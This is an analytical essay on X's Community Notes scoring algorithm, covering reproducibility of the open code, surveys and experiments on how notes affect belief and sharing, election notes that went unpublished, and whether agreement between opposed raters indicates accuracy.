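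The difference from the factorization is easiest to see on a graph that plots one note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues point out that, with the raters' values held fixed, the factorization amounts to fitting a straight line to these points. The slope of the line is the note's factor, and its height at viewpoint 0 is the note's intercept. A straight line fits poorly if, for example, moderates like a note and people at both extremes reject it.

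The Gaussian model, named for the bell curve, keeps the single viewpoint scale but combines the ratings differently. Methods of this kind typically estimate approval at several points along the scale, give the most weight to the raters nearest each point, and combine the estimates. The result can follow a curve that a straight line would miss. It also depends less on assumptions about people whose viewpoints are far from any actual rater's, though each local estimate uses fewer ratings.

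The Gaussian model is best understood as an experiment alongside the main system, not a replacement for it. At launch, X showed the model's additional notes only to a random test group. Andreou and Sirivianos include the model in their 2026 description of the deployed scorer. But Selvam and colleagues, writing with X's engineers in July 2026, still describe the factorization's intercept as the score that a note needs for public display.

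### Repeating the calculation

Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay is an early example of an outsider using the open code to check a scoring decision. A note on a post from China's foreign ministry had appeared and then vanished, which could easily look like a favour to a powerful government. Buterin used the published code and data to trace the removal through the scorer, whereas on most platforms he would have had to rely on the company's explanation.

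X publishes the scoring code, the guide, and files of notes, ratings, status histories and contributor records. Its policy is to update the data daily, with a 48-hour delay on ratings. To repeat a run, a researcher downloads the files, puts them in the same folder as the code and runs `main.py`. According to X's *Open-source code*, this produces a table of scores, statuses and explanations that match those of the live system at the time of the data.

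X runs prescoring and final scoring separately, each on the latest data. To reproduce the result exactly, a researcher needs prescoring data that is an hour older than the final scoring data, though X says this makes very little difference. The researcher also needs the notes' earlier statuses, because the 0.01 margin and the two-week lock depend on them.

There is good outside evidence that this works. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the live statuses. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because most notes are easy to get right. In January 2025, 88.1% of notes were Needs More Ratings, so a program that gave every note that label would have matched 88.1%. Only 7.9% were Helpful, so if every mismatch involved a Helpful note, about one in 26 Helpful notes would be wrong. Even so, 99.7% agreement makes a large set of secret rules unlikely.

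Andreou and Sirivianos ran a rougher test, using the basic factorization without X's additional models and filters. In pairs of one Helpful and one Not Helpful note, the Helpful note had the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. When they compared Helpful notes with all notes that X had not published, the figure was 88.0%. So the core model can separate Helpful notes from Not Helpful ones almost by itself, and X's other rules probably matter most for the many notes in between.

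The basic model also needs little computing power. Their later fit to 212.9 million ratings took about three hours on one modest graphics processor. Working with the complete code can require much more computing power and memory. Selvam and colleagues used a 40-core machine with a terabyte of memory for their experiments.

A successful rerun confirms that the published ratings and rules produce the published statuses. It can't show that every account belongs to a different person, that X chose the invited raters at random or that the files are complete. Outsiders also can't watch the code being developed, because X writes it in an internal repository and copies it to the public one whenever it deploys an update. In 2024 X welcomed outside analyses and ideas for alternative scorers but was still looking for a way to let people contribute directly to the core algorithm.

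Checking old decisions is harder than checking new ones. The rules change often, so a researcher needs the code from the right date as well as the data. X keeps only the newest data release online, so anyone checking a past decision must have saved a copy at the time. A new release can also be much smaller than the one before. Andreou and Sirivianos had 212.9 million usable ratings from the release of 14 June 2026 but only 55.7 million from that of 5 July, and they could no longer download the June ratings to repeat their own analysis. The publication Indicator reported in early 2026 that the flow of new data "occasionally pauses without explanation".

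### Open, but hard to explain

Buterin admired the scorer's openness but criticized its complexity. He contrasted the fairly short equation in the 2022 paper with the actual program, which runs the calculation several times and uses many coefficients that seem arbitrary. He called this an engineer's algorithm, the product of trial and error. An economist's algorithm, in his terms, would be simpler and have provable properties, including limits on how much damage an attacker could do.

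The criticism has become stronger since 2023. X can still truthfully say that a note needs support from people who usually disagree, but a note with an intercept of 0.45 can fail to appear for several reasons. It may be delayed, or have too few supporters on one side. A topic model may have blocked it, too many raters may have ticked the same criticism, or the invited raters may have liked it much less than the others did.

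Most of these rules have a sensible purpose, and a simpler scorer would probably be easier to game or would make more mistakes. But it would also be easier to check, and the team's case for trusting the notes depends on people being able to check them. X's data identifies the model that decided each note's status, so a specialist can often work out what happened, but ordinary contributors have to trust the specialist's explanation.

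## How well does it select notes, and what does it fail to show?

### The team's own tests

The earliest evidence comes from a 2022 paper by the people who built the algorithm. All eight worked at Twitter, and they ran two surveys of Twitter users and an experiment on the live site.

The team used the December 2021 survey, which had 7,387 respondents and covered 38 notes, to choose among its candidate algorithms. Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post's main claim. Notes that passed the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, no more than the whole pool of 38 notes did.

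That comparison is less clean than it looks, because the two methods chose notes on different posts. The paper's unweighted regressions imply these levels of agreement:

| Notes | Agreed with the post, no note shown | Agreed with the post, note shown | Published reduction (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| Passed the 84% rule | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Chosen by matrix factorization | 32% | 21% | 41% |

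The published reductions are weighted to represent Twitter's users, so they don't match the other two columns exactly. In every row, about a fifth of respondents agreed with the post even after seeing the note. The factorization did better because its notes were on posts that more people initially believed. Picking such notes is useful, but the factorization could have done so by luck. If each note had about the same number of respondents, the factorization selected only about nine notes, while the 84% rule selected about 34 of the 38.

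In April 2022 the team surveyed another 15,935 people about 46 newer notes, and the reduction was about 26%. This is the fairer estimate because the team had already chosen the algorithm, and an algorithm chosen for outperforming others usually does less well on new data. Some of these notes scored as low as 0.30, below the 0.40 needed for public display, so the reduction for published notes may have been larger. The team also left out posts it suspected of harmful misinformation, so the surveys don't cover the most dangerous posts.

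In April, 64% of respondents found the notes at least somewhat helpful, including 78% of Democrats, 53% of independents and 48% of Republicans. That partisan gap is wide for notes meant to appeal to both sides, though it had been wider under the old 84% rule. In December, 47% of Republicans had found the factorization's notes helpful, with a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 35% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Among Democrats, the figures were 75% and 71%. The April notes reduced agreement with the posts by similar amounts in both parties.

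The notes made no significant difference when the team asked respondents whether a post was accurate, rather than whether they agreed with its main claim. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some readers accept that the claim is false but still call the post accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a note can correct a claim without much affecting the post's credibility.

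The sharing experiment is stronger evidence because it measured behavior on Twitter rather than survey answers. In August and September 2022, people who could see notes liked the posts 28–34% less often than a control group and retweeted them 28–30% less often. But the experiment compared notes with no notes, so it can't show that bridging picks better notes than another method would.

Independent researchers found a similar effect after a note appears, but a much smaller one over the life of a post. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had no note but had spread in the same way until then. Notes reduced subsequent reposts by 45.7% but total reposts by only 11.4%, because about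 three-quarters of the sharing came before the note.

### Unwritten notes and withheld notes

Most criticism of Community Notes concerns posts that show no note. In October 2026 the watchdog NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of its sample of X posts making false claims about the US midterm elections had no note. Only 13 posts had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), which implies a sample of about 190. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) adds that posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims went unflagged. Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

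The 93.1% figure combines several kinds of failure. There may have been no note, too few ratings, or plenty of ratings but disagreement among the raters. Only the last kind of failure results directly from bridging.

The algorithm can only select notes that contributors have written, and many requested notes go unwritten. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025 in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. They found that contributors had proposed a note on only 12.5% of the posts for which users had requested one, though most of those posts had a single request and many probably needed no note.

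Before the 2024 US presidential election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, examined 283 misleading election posts. For 209 of them, or 74%, accurate notes existed but X was not displaying them, Fortune (2024) reported. Those posts had 2.2 billion views, according to VOA.

In June 2026, disagreement among raters blocked dozens of accurate notes about one false claim. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated Pratt's. Across the two updates he received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor from the Trump administration checked the county's public records and called the claim false.

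In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 notes appeared on the posts. Nearly all of them were deadlocked, according to a university dashboard that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings.

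The algorithm sometimes correctly withholds a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The clip was current, and X never displayed the note to the public. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a now-deleted tweet.

### Why elections do worse

In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues warned that an algorithm that requires agreement between opponents might, in an extreme case, pick good notes only on trivial topics. However, they were already seeing good notes on contentious political and health topics.

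Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted the factorization to find out which disagreement the algorithm was bridging. They compared its viewpoint axis with a separate measure of politics, based on which members of parliament an account follows. The axis matched the main political divide fairly well in all 13 countries they compared. An account's political position predicted whether notes on its posts had positive or negative factors on that axis, with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

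So the algorithm does look for agreement across the divide that matters most in each country. The cost is that notes on subjects close to that divide rarely get through. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, 12.0% became Helpful, 2.8% became Not Helpful and 85.2% stayed unresolved. Notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
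|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| UK general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| French legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| German federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation became Helpful.

These gaps alone don't prove that accurate election notes went unpublished. Elections probably attract more bad notes, so even a perfect algorithm would publish a smaller share of election notes. But the 209 election posts from 2024 and the Los Angeles case make it hard to believe that bad notes explain the whole difference.

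Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also point out that X partly controls how much divisive material goes without a note, because it sets the limit on a note's factor and the penalties in the factorization. With looser settings, X would publish more notes on elections, including more partisan ones.

### A test with known answers

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. Because a real note's true score is unknown, they simulated notes and raters whose qualities they knew, then checked whether the algorithm published the right notes.

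When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the researchers then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as sparse and uneven as on X, the algorithm missed more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. All these raters were honest. The missing ratings are probably the main reason for the difference, since the penalty on intercepts pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

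The simulation counts a note as "helpful" if its true intercept and factor meet X's basic thresholds. The results therefore measure how well the algorithm applies its own standard, not how well it identifies accurate notes.

Truong and colleagues also found that a small minority of dishonest raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. That is a serious weakness in the core method, but they used the basic thresholds, so the result doesn't show how much X's later safeguards help.

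### Notes that disappear

A note that wins enough agreement to appear may later lose it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Yuwei Chuai and two colleagues tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% later lost Helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health and from posts by influential authors. They were also more likely to disappear from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning authors.

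Publication itself seems to be part of the reason notes disappear. Ratings surged once a note became visible. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more favourable, while those with opposing rating histories became more hostile. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the hostile ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances.

Some of these notes would have disappeared anyway. A note can appear as soon as its score crosses the threshold, so a disproportionate share of displayed notes had a lucky run of early ratings, and many of those will fall below it as more ratings arrive. In other cases, later raters will have caught a real mistake. The study's data predate the longer waits that X introduced in March 2025 to reduce reversals, so the rate may now be lower.

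Goyal and colleagues designed a quality-sensitive method to learn more from each rating, which would make scores depend less on luck. They tested it on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes. When they estimated raters' sensitivity to quality from separate halves of the data, the estimates agreed, which suggests that this sensitivity is a stable trait. In simulated data, where the researchers knew which raters were good, the method separated them from bad ones with an AUC above 0.94.

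Because the method needs fewer ratings, it could help good notes appear sooner. But there is no ground truth for the quality of real notes, so the researchers measured accuracy by how close an early score came to the score based on many more ratings. Reaching that score faster would help a note that is short of ratings much more than it would help the Los Angeles notes, which had plenty of ratings but no agreement.

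### Would a disputed note have helped?

Baxter defends withholding disputed notes by arguing that they would change few minds. In the Asterisk interview, he allows that someone might write a better note that changes more minds. He also thinks it is "probably a good thing" that X doesn't show every proposed note, since some are inaccurate or badly written.

The December 2021 survey gives him some support. Subtracting the notes that the factorization chose from the unweighted results implies that the remaining notes had little effect. About 21% of respondents agreed with those posts when they saw no note, and 20% agreed when they saw one. But few people believed those posts even without a note, so even an excellent note would have had little to correct.

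Baxter's argument is also weaker for readers who have not taken a side. A note about the Los Angeles count might have failed to persuade Pratt's most committed supporters and still informed many other people who saw those posts. Raters chose to join the programme and to rate that note, so a deadlock among them is poor evidence that the wider audience would have learned nothing. Coleman's worry that seemingly unfair notes could damage trust in the whole system is a better reason to withhold them, but he raised it as a possibility, not as something the team had measured.

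### Is agreement a good sign of accuracy?

Baxter says that people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree on a note only "when the notes are also very accurate". He cites a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA that found the notes it reviewed on COVID-19 vaccines to be highly accurate.

Whether agreement indicates accuracy depends on why people approve of notes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each camp approves of 60% of the notes it has no political reason to oppose and 10% of the notes it has a political reason to oppose. If the two camps judge independently, the chances that both approve of a note are as follows.

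| Note | Camp A approves | Camp B approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and neither camp minds | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Accurate, but unwelcome to Camp B | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| False, and unwelcome to Camp B | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| False, but both camps already believe it | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Requiring agreement works well against falsehoods that only one camp accepts, but it does nothing against mistakes that both camps share. In this example, it also blocks an accurate but unwelcome note as often as a false one. If raters behave this way, the absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is true.

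Baxter would reject the 10% approval rate for accurate but unwelcome notes, because he expects hostile raters to check the sources. If they approved of such notes 30% of the time, both camps would approve 18% of the time, three times as often as for the false note. His example is a note explaining that a video of a bombing is two years old, which people can accept even if they disagree about the war.

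Some evidence suggests that raters respond to good sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of US notes citing professional fact-checkers became Helpful, well above the average. Writers who cite fact-checkers may also be better at writing notes, so the sources may not fully explain the higher rate. In Los Angeles, official records and a prosecutor from the raters' own political side did not convince the doubters.

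Simulations by Truong and colleagues only partly support Baxter's related claim that polarization can raise the quality of published notes. When raters were more polarized, a smaller share of the published notes was unhelpful. But when the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful by the simulation's standard.

The team also found errors in high-scoring notes. Before the April 2022 survey, it removed three notes because they were wrong about matters of broad public interest, leaving the 46 that respondents saw. All three had scored at least 0.30, which put them in the top 6% of notes at the time, although some may have been below the threshold for publication.
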